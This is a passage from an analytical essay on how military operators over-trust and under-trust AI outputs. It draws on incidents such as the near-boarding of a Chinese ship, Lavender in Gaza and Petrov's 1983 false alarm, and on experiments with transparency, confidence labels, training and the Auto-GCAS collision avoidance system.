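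Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises what CNN's sources said. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined this with public information and classified signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake.

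The analyst seems to have over-trusted the chatbot. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but cautions that CNN did not establish exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. The story relies on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

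The commanders made a different mistake. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report looked like any other. If nobody had told the commanders about the chatbot, they were trusting a colleague and an official format, and their opinion of AI may have played no part. The formatting made it harder for all recipients to tell a well-sourced claim from an invented one.

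Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources.

CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, and that the US military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying targets. Without a better way to check, commanders may come to distrust every report that mentions AI. That would protect them from another false alarm, but they could also dismiss a correct report that a ship is carrying weapons components.

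### The strike on the Minab school

Discussions of over-trust often include the American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Nobody has publicly established that an AI system nominated the school as a target.

Keating writes that the likely cause was outdated data in the Maven Smart System, but he describes Maven's role as an open question. Palantir, which makes Maven, later changed the software so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. The change would be a sensible precaution however the school came to be on the target list, so it is weak evidence about what happened.

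To count the strike as over-trust, investigators would have to show that a system presented the building as a target and that officers trusted this output more than they should have. If the error came from an old database entry, analysts using the same entry without AI could have made the same mistake. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that people without privileged access can rarely tell exactly what role a decision-support system played in a particular use of force.

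### Fast approvals in Gaza and reluctance in experiments

Reports from Gaza describe deference on a much larger scale. According to Keating, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time. Some approvals took 20 seconds, according to press reports.

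Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute how Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. They make this point in a footnote and do not address the wider controversy, so it does not establish what happened in individual strikes.

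If commanders knew Lavender's error rate and accepted it, they had set a low threshold for acting on its output rather than over-trusted it. Critics can object to that threshold on legal and moral grounds even if everyone involved understood exactly how accurate the system was, so better-calibrated trust would not answer the objection.

A short check also gives an operator little chance to tell correct nominations from wrong ones. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each name and approves them all passes on all 100 errors. If a longer check would catch 60 of the errors but also reject 45 correct nominations, the 20-second approvals put 60 more people in danger by mistake. These numbers are invented, and it is unknown how many errors a longer check would have caught in Gaza.

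The Israeli experiments found that participants preferred intelligence from human officers, which seems to suggest under-trust of AI, but people with that preference could still approve too many of an AI's targets.

Whether operators already had an opinion may also explain part of the difference. Lavender would usually have named people the operator did not know, so the operator had no earlier judgement for the output to contradict. Under-trust is most likely when people already have an opinion, as the West Point cadets did. Reports of quick approvals in Gaza are therefore weak evidence of how the same operators would have treated an output that contradicted their own judgement.

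Soldiers also have less freedom than survey participants. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault would lie with senior decision-makers. An officer working through a long list for a commander who wants more targets might approve a nomination they would reject in a questionnaire.

Journalists and experimenters also get their evidence from different people. Someone who contacts a reporter about a targeting system has usually seen something that disturbed them, and approving a strike too quickly is more disturbing than turning down a valid one. Experimenters recruit people regardless of what they have seen, but cannot reproduce the grief, anger and fatigue of a war. A more realistic experiment would show participants the output first, make them work through hundreds of cases and vary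 the orders they are given.

### Why over-trust gets more attention

Rejecting a correct AI output often leaves no evidence of the mistake, whereas accepting a wrong one can lead to wreckage, casualties and an official inquiry. If the chatbot had correctly found weapons components aboard a ship and an officer had dismissed the finding as a hallucination, the ship would have sailed on and CNN would probably have had no story.

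If accepted errors come to light more often than mistaken rejections, the rarer failure can look more common. Suppose that in a year a force's operators accept 10 wrong outputs and reject 40 correct ones. If 90% of the accepted errors but only 5% of the mistaken rejections come to light, the force's records will show nine cases of over-trust and two of under-trust. A mistaken rejection is more likely to be discovered when an operator dismisses a warning of an attack that then happens.

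Kahn and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the emphasis on automation bias. AI errors now tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures, so people worry about missing them. Research on moral judgement also shows that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equally bad.

Recent debate reflects this emphasis on over-trust. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) identifies three ways AI could damage command, none of which is rejecting good advice. It cites earlier research for the claim that people in high-stakes settings accept 60% to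 80% of automated recommendations even when these are demonstrably wrong. That figure is second-hand and far higher than the rough estimate for West Point cadets, who followed about 10% of the wrong advice that contradicted their correct answers.

International texts on military AI also single out automation bias. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under its training provision, which Kahn and colleagues quote, personnel should understand what AI systems can and cannot do, partly "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". They also quote a provisional May 2025 text from the United Nations group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, under which states should "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible.

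Neither passage mentions under-trust. The Declaration's wording covers it indirectly, since an operator who understands a system's capabilities has less reason to reject its correct outputs. The UN directive has no such wording. The emphasis on over-trust makes sense in texts meant to prevent unlawful attacks, but a force could satisfy a demand to reduce automation bias just by making its operators reject more outputs, including correct warnings that civilians are present.

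Kane and Chaudhry are among the few recent commentators to discuss both over-trust and under-trust. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires adoption of leading AI models within 30 days of their release, which they argue leaves too little time for testing. Operators may defer to a model because its recommendations are articulate and precise, or they may learn to distrust it and work around it because nobody has identified its weaknesses. Kane and Chaudhry give no figures for how often either happens. Their proposed remedy is still promising, because test results broken down by task would help operators see where to rely on a model and where to doubt it.

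### Whether scepticism is the safer error

Someone could accept that both failures are harmful and still prefer under-trust when force is involved. They could argue that a strike on the wrong people is irreversible, whereas an operator who wrongly rejects a target may get another chance.

The argument holds when the output is a recommendation to attack and the operator would otherwise do nothing. If a system labels a vehicle hostile and a sceptical operator declines to fire, the people inside survive. They may be enemy fighters who go on to kill someone, but the operator has not killed civilians by mistake.

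Scepticism fails to protect civilians when the operator is already inclined to shoot and the system labels the track "civilian", because a sceptical operator goes back to their own judgement and fires. An operator who is 95% sure that a radar track is hostile has odds of 19 to 1. If they should fire only at odds above 9 to 1, a "civilian" output has to cut their odds by only a little more than half to stop the shot. A system that is right 68% of the time on both hostile and civilian tracks can do that. An operator who demands near-certainty from the system before changing their mind will kill civilians they could have spared by heeding even a mediocre classifier.

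Missile defence is harder still, because both errors can kill people on the operator's own side. If Patriot crews in 2003 had rejected every output, they would have spared two aircraft but let nine ballistic missiles through. Doubting only some outputs would have been much better. A crew that knew how broad the criteria for the "anti-radiation missile" label were, and questioned only that label, could have spared the Tornado without letting any ballistic missiles through.

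The safety of scepticism therefore depends on what the operator would do without the AI output. A general instruction to be wary of AI does not account for this, and could make an operator more likely to hold fire on one track and more likely to shoot on the next.

### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

The best-known example in favour of scepticism is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty when the satellite warning system Oko reported an American missile launch just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation because its forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov correctly judged the warning false and, in Keating's account, took the risk of not alerting his superiors to an attack.

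Petrov rejected a wrong output, so his decision was not under-trust in the sense used here. It also did not require a low opinion of Oko. If the chance of an American attack that night was 1 in 10,000, and Oko was 1,000 times more likely to report a launch during an attack than on a quiet night, the report would raise the chance of an attack to only about 9%. An officer who trusted Oko as much as it deserved should still have thought the alarm was probably false. Petrov later said he also doubted the alarm because he did not believe the United States would start a nuclear war with only a handful of missiles.

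Petrov's success alone cannot show that he was good at judging warnings. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have made the same decision that night, but would also have dismissed a real attack. Petrov's reasons are better evidence, because they would have led him to a different decision if Oko had reported hundreds of missiles and ground radars had confirmed them.

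## Ways to raise acceptance of correct outputs without raising acceptance of wrong ones

Better displays, training and published test results can all lead operators to accept more outputs. Whether that helps depends on how much the acceptance rate changes for correct outputs and how much it changes for wrong ones.

Take the operator who is right 75% of the time and works with a system that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Suppose a training course raises their acceptance of correct contradicting outputs from 50% to 70%, and of wrong ones from 10% to 30%. Over 2,000 cases they will correct 90 more of their own mistakes and make 30 more new ones. The course reduces harm only if each new mistake does less than three times the damage of each one avoided. In the notation used earlier, where only the system is right in a share *p* of cases and only the operator in a share *q*,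 a measure reduces harm when:

$$p \times \Delta r \times \text{harm of rejecting a correct output} > q \times \Delta s \times \text{harm of accepting a wrong one}$$

A measure that raises *r* and leaves *s* alone passes this test whatever the harms are.

### Showing how a system reached its output

Military researchers have mostly studied "transparency", which means showing operators a system's aims, reasoning and predicted results. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had participants direct several kinds of uncrewed vehicle while software recommended a first and second choice of plan. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because of information the software had not used, such as the commander's intent. Performance and trust rose with the level of transparency, without extra workload or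 slower responses. Seeing which information the software had used may have helped participants notice what was missing.

The abstract reports overall performance, not separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs. However, a systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describes an experiment in which transparency improved both acceptance of correct proposals and rejection of wrong ones.

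*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reported how often people accepted correct recommendations and how often they accepted wrong ones in a similar task. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time.

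For half of the missions, the display showed only how much weight the program gave each factor. For the other half, it also showed the program's calculations as bar graphs, with symbols for conditions such as rain. If the program's calculations left out rain on a vehicle's route, the graph had no rain symbol, so a student could catch the mistake by comparing the graph with the map. About half of the students also saw whether the program was "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

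| Display | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail, no confidence label | 85% | 28% |
| More detail, no confidence label | 91% | 27% |
| Less detail, "somewhat confident" | 85% | 26% |
| Less detail, "highly confident" | 89% | 38% |
| More detail, "somewhat confident" | 89% | 25% |
| More detail, "highly confident" | 93% | 33% |

Without confidence labels, the extra detail raised acceptance of correct recommendations by six points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose from about 82% to 87%. These students had averaged 84% in practice missions without the program, so the program seems to have helped them only when it showed its calculations. The comparison is rough because the practice missions came first.

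As in the Fort Sill experiment, the students did not first record their own judgement, so the 91% probably overstates how often they accepted correct recommendations that contradicted it.

Disappointingly, the students still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, even though the graphs contained the evidence against them. The detail made students better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones but also more willing to agree overall, so they accepted wrong recommendations about as often as they did without it. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people accept more wrong advice and become worse at telling it from right advice.

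Explanations worked less well in the mostly civilian experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Showing similar examples, or the features that influenced an output, had no effect on appropriate reliance. This may be because the features behind a wrong output can look as sensible as those behind a correct one. Source data is more promising because an operator can check the output against it. It appears to have closed the gap between AI and human officers in the Israeli targeting experiments, but that result doesn't include the acceptance rate for either correct or wrong outputs.

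Operators also need time to use an explanation. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed air traffic controllers two kinds of software agent directing simulated traffic. The controllers found the explanations somewhat helpful. Their trust depended on whether they could make sense of the explanations during live work and whether the agents' actions seemed professionally competent. These preliminary findings concern trust and do not include acceptance rates.

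### Agreement and trust in a triage pilot

An explanation has to overcome people's tendency to trust a system that agrees with them. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) tested how explanations and agreement affected trust among 263 civilians with no medical training. Participants first chose which casualty to treat in a series of emergencies. They then saw what a hypothetical AI had chosen in similar cases and rated their trust in it. One group saw the AI's explanations automatically, another had to press a button to see them, and the third received none.

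Among participants with the button, the odds of a higher trust rating were 87% higher when they agreed with the AI. Displaying the explanation automatically made almost no difference. Omitting the explanation lowered the odds by 36% when the AI disagreed with the participant, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

According to the paper's abstract, explanations had the greatest effect when people already agreed with the AI. The published model does not support that. Its estimates suggest a smaller effect in that case, where omitting the explanation multiplied the odds by about 0.90, but the difference between 0.64 and 0.90 could easily be chance.

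The pilot did not measure how often people accept correct or wrong outputs, because participants never accepted or rejected anything and the researchers deliberately chose dilemmas with no agreed right answer. Still, if people trust an AI less when it disagrees with them, they will start out less inclined to accept a correct output that contradicts their view.

### Stated confidence and test history

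If a system is right more often when it reports high confidence, operators have reason to accept its high-confidence outputs more readily. Averaged over both displays, the students accepted 91% of correct recommendations and 36% of wrong ones when the program was highly confident, compared with 87% and 26% when it was somewhat confident. The label changed how readily they accepted recommendations but did not make them better at spotting errors. Students who saw labels did no better overall than those who did not.

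The students were sensible to move their threshold, but arguably moved it too little. Tatasciore and colleagues had correctly told them that "highly confident" recommendations were right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" ones 60%. A student who accepted every highly confident recommendation would have been right 90% of the time, but with the less detailed display, students were right in only about 86% of those missions. This is modest evidence of under-trust, because the students knew the program's accuracy and lost points by overruling it. Answers that ran out of time also counted as wrong, which may explain part of the gap.

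A low-confidence label can also lead operators to reject correct advice. McGuirl and Sarter, whom Tatasciore and colleagues cite, gave pilots a decision aid for ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many said they always rejected low-confidence advice, even when it was correct. If low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, a pilot who is right only half the time without the aid should usually accept it.

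Other results on showing an AI's uncertainty are also discouraging. Raees and Papangelis list it among the measures with no effect. Konaev and colleagues describe tests with a robotic mule that accompanies infantry, in which information about the robot's aims, logic and expected results raised trust, but adding information about its uncertainty did not raise it further.

Test history works like a confidence label for the whole system. West Point cadets changed their answers more often for a "well-tested" adviser, although it was no more accurate than the untested one. A test record therefore helps only if it describes the conditions operators face. Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of trials how reliable an aid was. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, participants then rejected correct advice from the less reliable aid less often when transparency was greater,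 and they were better at catching its errors. Greater transparency did not help them catch the more reliable aid's errors, perhaps because they checked that aid less closely.

### Practice with known errors

Operators can learn through practice what correct and wrong outputs look like, provided they find out afterwards which were which. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, built such feedback into an F-16 simulator. Fourteen people with a military flying background and fourteen novices flew four missions against enemy air defences, each with four drones. In every mission, the drones' combined sensors scored five radar signals, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Some scores were misleading. Participants could check a score against each drone's own readings, and after every decision they received a report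 on whether they had been right, even if they had dismissed the signal as a decoy.

On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.82 in the missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 in those with mostly bad ones. Trust stayed high when a mission began with three good recommendations and ended with two bad ones, and stayed low when it began with three bad ones and ended with two good ones, although two recommendations at the end gave participants little chance to change their minds. Trust did not carry over to the next mission. An instructor who puts all the errors at the start of an exercise could therefore teach distrust, and one who saves them for the end could leave trainees too trusting. Mixing errors with correct outputs throughout the exercise avoids both problems.

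Participants followed more recommendations in the two "good" missions, where eight of the ten recommendations were correct, than in the "bad" missions, where two of the ten were. The published averages mix correct and wrong recommendations, so this comparison also doesn't give the acceptance rate for either kind. In an earlier study of civilian search-and-rescue drones, Hartzler, Scielzo and others separated complying with a recommendation, verifying it and rejecting it. That distinction would help here, because a pilot who checks a score before accepting it is behaving very differently from one who accepts it without checking.

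Pilots' trust was also hard to measure in the simulator. Participants rated their trust on a cockpit tablet, which blinked after 45 seconds without a rating. These ratings did not significantly predict how often participants complied, but a questionnaire after each mission predicted it moderately well (r = 0.48). Scielzo and Lin also tried wrist sensors, but the cockpit's metal shell blocked much of the signal and the remaining heart-rate data was noisy.

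Everyone in that experiment flew with feedback, so it cannot show how much the feedback helped. Konaev and colleagues report that training can make people less complacent by teaching them how reliable a system is, or more complacent by making it familiar. They cite a simulator study in which all 25 pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the other engine readings were normal. The more experienced pilots were worse at detecting automation failures. Years of correct outputs evidently do not teach people to recognise wrong ones, so exercises have to include wrong outputs. Instructors should also tell trainees the real error rate. Otherwise, an exercise in which 25% of the outputs are wrong could teach them to distrust a system that is wrong 2% of the time.

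### Recording overrides and checking who was right

Exercises cannot reproduce every condition in the field, so a force also needs to learn from real decisions. It could log each operator's judgement and reasons before and after they see an output, then investigate a random sample of cases. The sample needs to be random because nobody normally follows up an output that an analyst has dismissed, as in the example of the unchecked missile launcher.

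Suppose 500 AI outputs contradicted a unit's analysts, who overrode 200 and accepted 300. Investigators check 50 at random from each group and find that 15 of the overridden outputs and 40 of the accepted ones were correct. This suggests that about 60 of the 200 overridden outputs and 240 of the 300 accepted ones were correct. The analysts therefore accepted about 240 of 300 correct outputs (80%) and 60 of 200 wrong ones (30%). If the investigators had checked only overrides, they could have estimated that 30% were mistaken, but they could not have calculated either acceptance rate.

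No published study seems to have tested whether an override record improves later decisions. The closest existing idea is auditability. Konaev and colleagues suggest that a record of what happened could help restore trust after a malfunction, and note that US defence principles for AI call for auditable methods and data. Those principles concern how engineers build and document a system, whereas an override record would also show how people used it.

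If commanders used the record only to punish overrides, operators would accept more outputs, both correct and wrong, for fear of blame. Commanders would have to examine wrong outputs that operators accepted as well as correct ones they rejected, and judge each decision by what the operator knew at the time.

### Judging before or after seeing the output

An interface can prompt operators for their own judgement before displaying the output, or display it from the start. Operators who judge first form an independent opinion, but they can become committed to it even if it is wrong. Showing the output first avoids that commitment, but operators can then start from the system's answer and adjust too little, as some of the Fort Sill students may have done.

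In an invented example, the operator who is right 75% of the time judges first, then accepts 50% of the correct outputs that contradict them and 10% of the wrong ones. If they see the output first, they end up with the system's answer in 80% of the cases where it is correct and 50% of those where it is wrong. Over 2,000 cases, seeing the output first corrects 135 more mistakes but causes 60 more. Showing the output first is therefore better unless a new mistake does more than 2.25 times as much harm as an avoided one. That may favour showing a missile warning immediately, when the operator would have no time to judge first anyway, and asking for an independent judgement before a proposed strike.

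Raees and Papangelis do not settle which order is better. Only four of the experiments they reviewed showed people the advice from the start. They list "cognitive forcing" among the measures that helped. It makes people think before they accept advice, for example by requiring them to answer first. But researchers have mainly used it against over-reliance, so it may lead people to reject more wrong advice while doing little to increase acceptance of correct advice.

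Second opinions also helped. A force could send disputed cases to a second operator without saying which answer came from the software. That operator would have no earlier answer to defend and no reason to favour the first operator's. The first operator might also find it easier to back down if allowed to record a judgement privately before telling a superior.

### The collision avoidance system that pilots came to accept

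The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is one of the few systems in service whose users overcame early doubts. It takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, levels the wings, pulls up hard and hands control back. Pilots can crash a working aircraft if they pass out under high acceleration or misjudge which way they are flying. Joseph Lyons, who also studied fighter pilots' trust in drones, said in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust* that pilots initially "did not really like" giving up control.

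Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots about what had shaped their trust in the system. The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. Its designers had put "do no harm" first, then "do not impede", and ranked "avoid collision" below both.

To find out what pilots would count as a nuisance, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their limit of comfort. The "nuisance budget" was the time between that point and the last moment at which a maximum pull-up would clear the ground. If pilots pulled up three seconds before that last moment, for instance, the system could intervene at any time in those three seconds without annoying them.

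The test pilots also gained trust by seeing the system work. Its pull-up matched their training, and two arrows on the cockpit display moved together as an intervention approached, so the intervention did not surprise them. Niedober et al. (2014), who studied the engineers' side, credit the close fit between the engineers' culture and the test pilots'. Lyons and colleagues found that the test pilots became much more accepting once the developers had dealt with the fear of interference.

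The Air Force introduced Auto-GCAS to its F-16 fleet in late 2014. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reported the system's first credited save, over Syria, along with interviews at several bases and a large survey of attitudes. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) asked F-16 pilots how their opinions had changed during the first year and what stories they had heard about the system. Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016) reported that the system had a fourth confirmed save by September 2016. The pilot was a foreign trainee with the Arizona Air National Guard, and AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes his visit to the engineers and test pilots who developed the system.

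These accounts show that pilots' attitudes improved, but not how much their behaviour changed. Pilots can switch the system off, so the closest equivalent to an acceptance rate would be how often they left it on, which the accounts do not report. Over-trust is also possible. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who expects the system to save them might fly more aggressively, and might even use the arrows to judge how low they can go. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) repeats researchers' calls for more study of both misuse and disuse.

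The lesson may not carry over to systems that only give advice, because Auto-GCAS acts by itself. Earlier systems only warned the pilot and did not prevent enough crashes. An unconscious pilot could not respond, and a disoriented one might misread a correct warning or make the wrong manoeuvre. Auto-GCAS solved that problem by not requiring the pilot to accept each output. Armed forces cannot do the same for a proposed strike if they want a person to decide.

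Pilots can also usually see whether there was a mountain in front of them, whereas an analyst may never learn whether a truck was a missile launcher. An adversary may disguise a launcher, which doesn't happen with mountains. The order of work does seem transferable. The developers first removed the outputs that pilots had good reason to resent, instead of asking pilots to put up with them.

### When a measure becomes persuasion

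Critics could object that these methods just make operators more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it is correct. Some of the evidence supports them. The detailed graphs made students more willing to agree with the program, and in the triage pilot, agreement raised trust even though neither choice was correct. Smith and colleagues ran that pilot for a DARPA programme that studies whether people delegate more to an AI matched to their own way of deciding. An AI that copies an operator's judgement may win their trust, but it will also copy their mistakes and so contradict them less often when they are wrong.

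Scielzo and Lin hope for displays that measure a pilot's trust during flight and change the information shown to correct it. Such a display could help a pilot who is ignoring good recommendations. It could also reduce the justified distrust of a pilot who has noticed that the sensors are failing, because the software can't tell the two pilots apart unless it can determine which recommendations are right.

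Measuring acceptance of correct outputs separately from acceptance of wrong ones shows whether a new display helps operators tell them apart or just persuades them to accept more. If both rates rise, the designers have to say so, and commanders can decide whether the gain justifies the added errors. If only acceptance of correct outputs rises, operators are using the system better.

Showing that a change doesn't raise acceptance of wrong outputs requires tests with enough wrong outputs. A system that is right 99% of the time produces about ten errors in 1,000 outputs. If operators accept two of them before a change and four after it, the difference could easily be chance. Testers would have to plant more errors in exercises, including convincing ones. Someone other than the supplier should choose these errors, because a supplier that wants high acceptance has an incentive to choose ones that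 anyone would catch.
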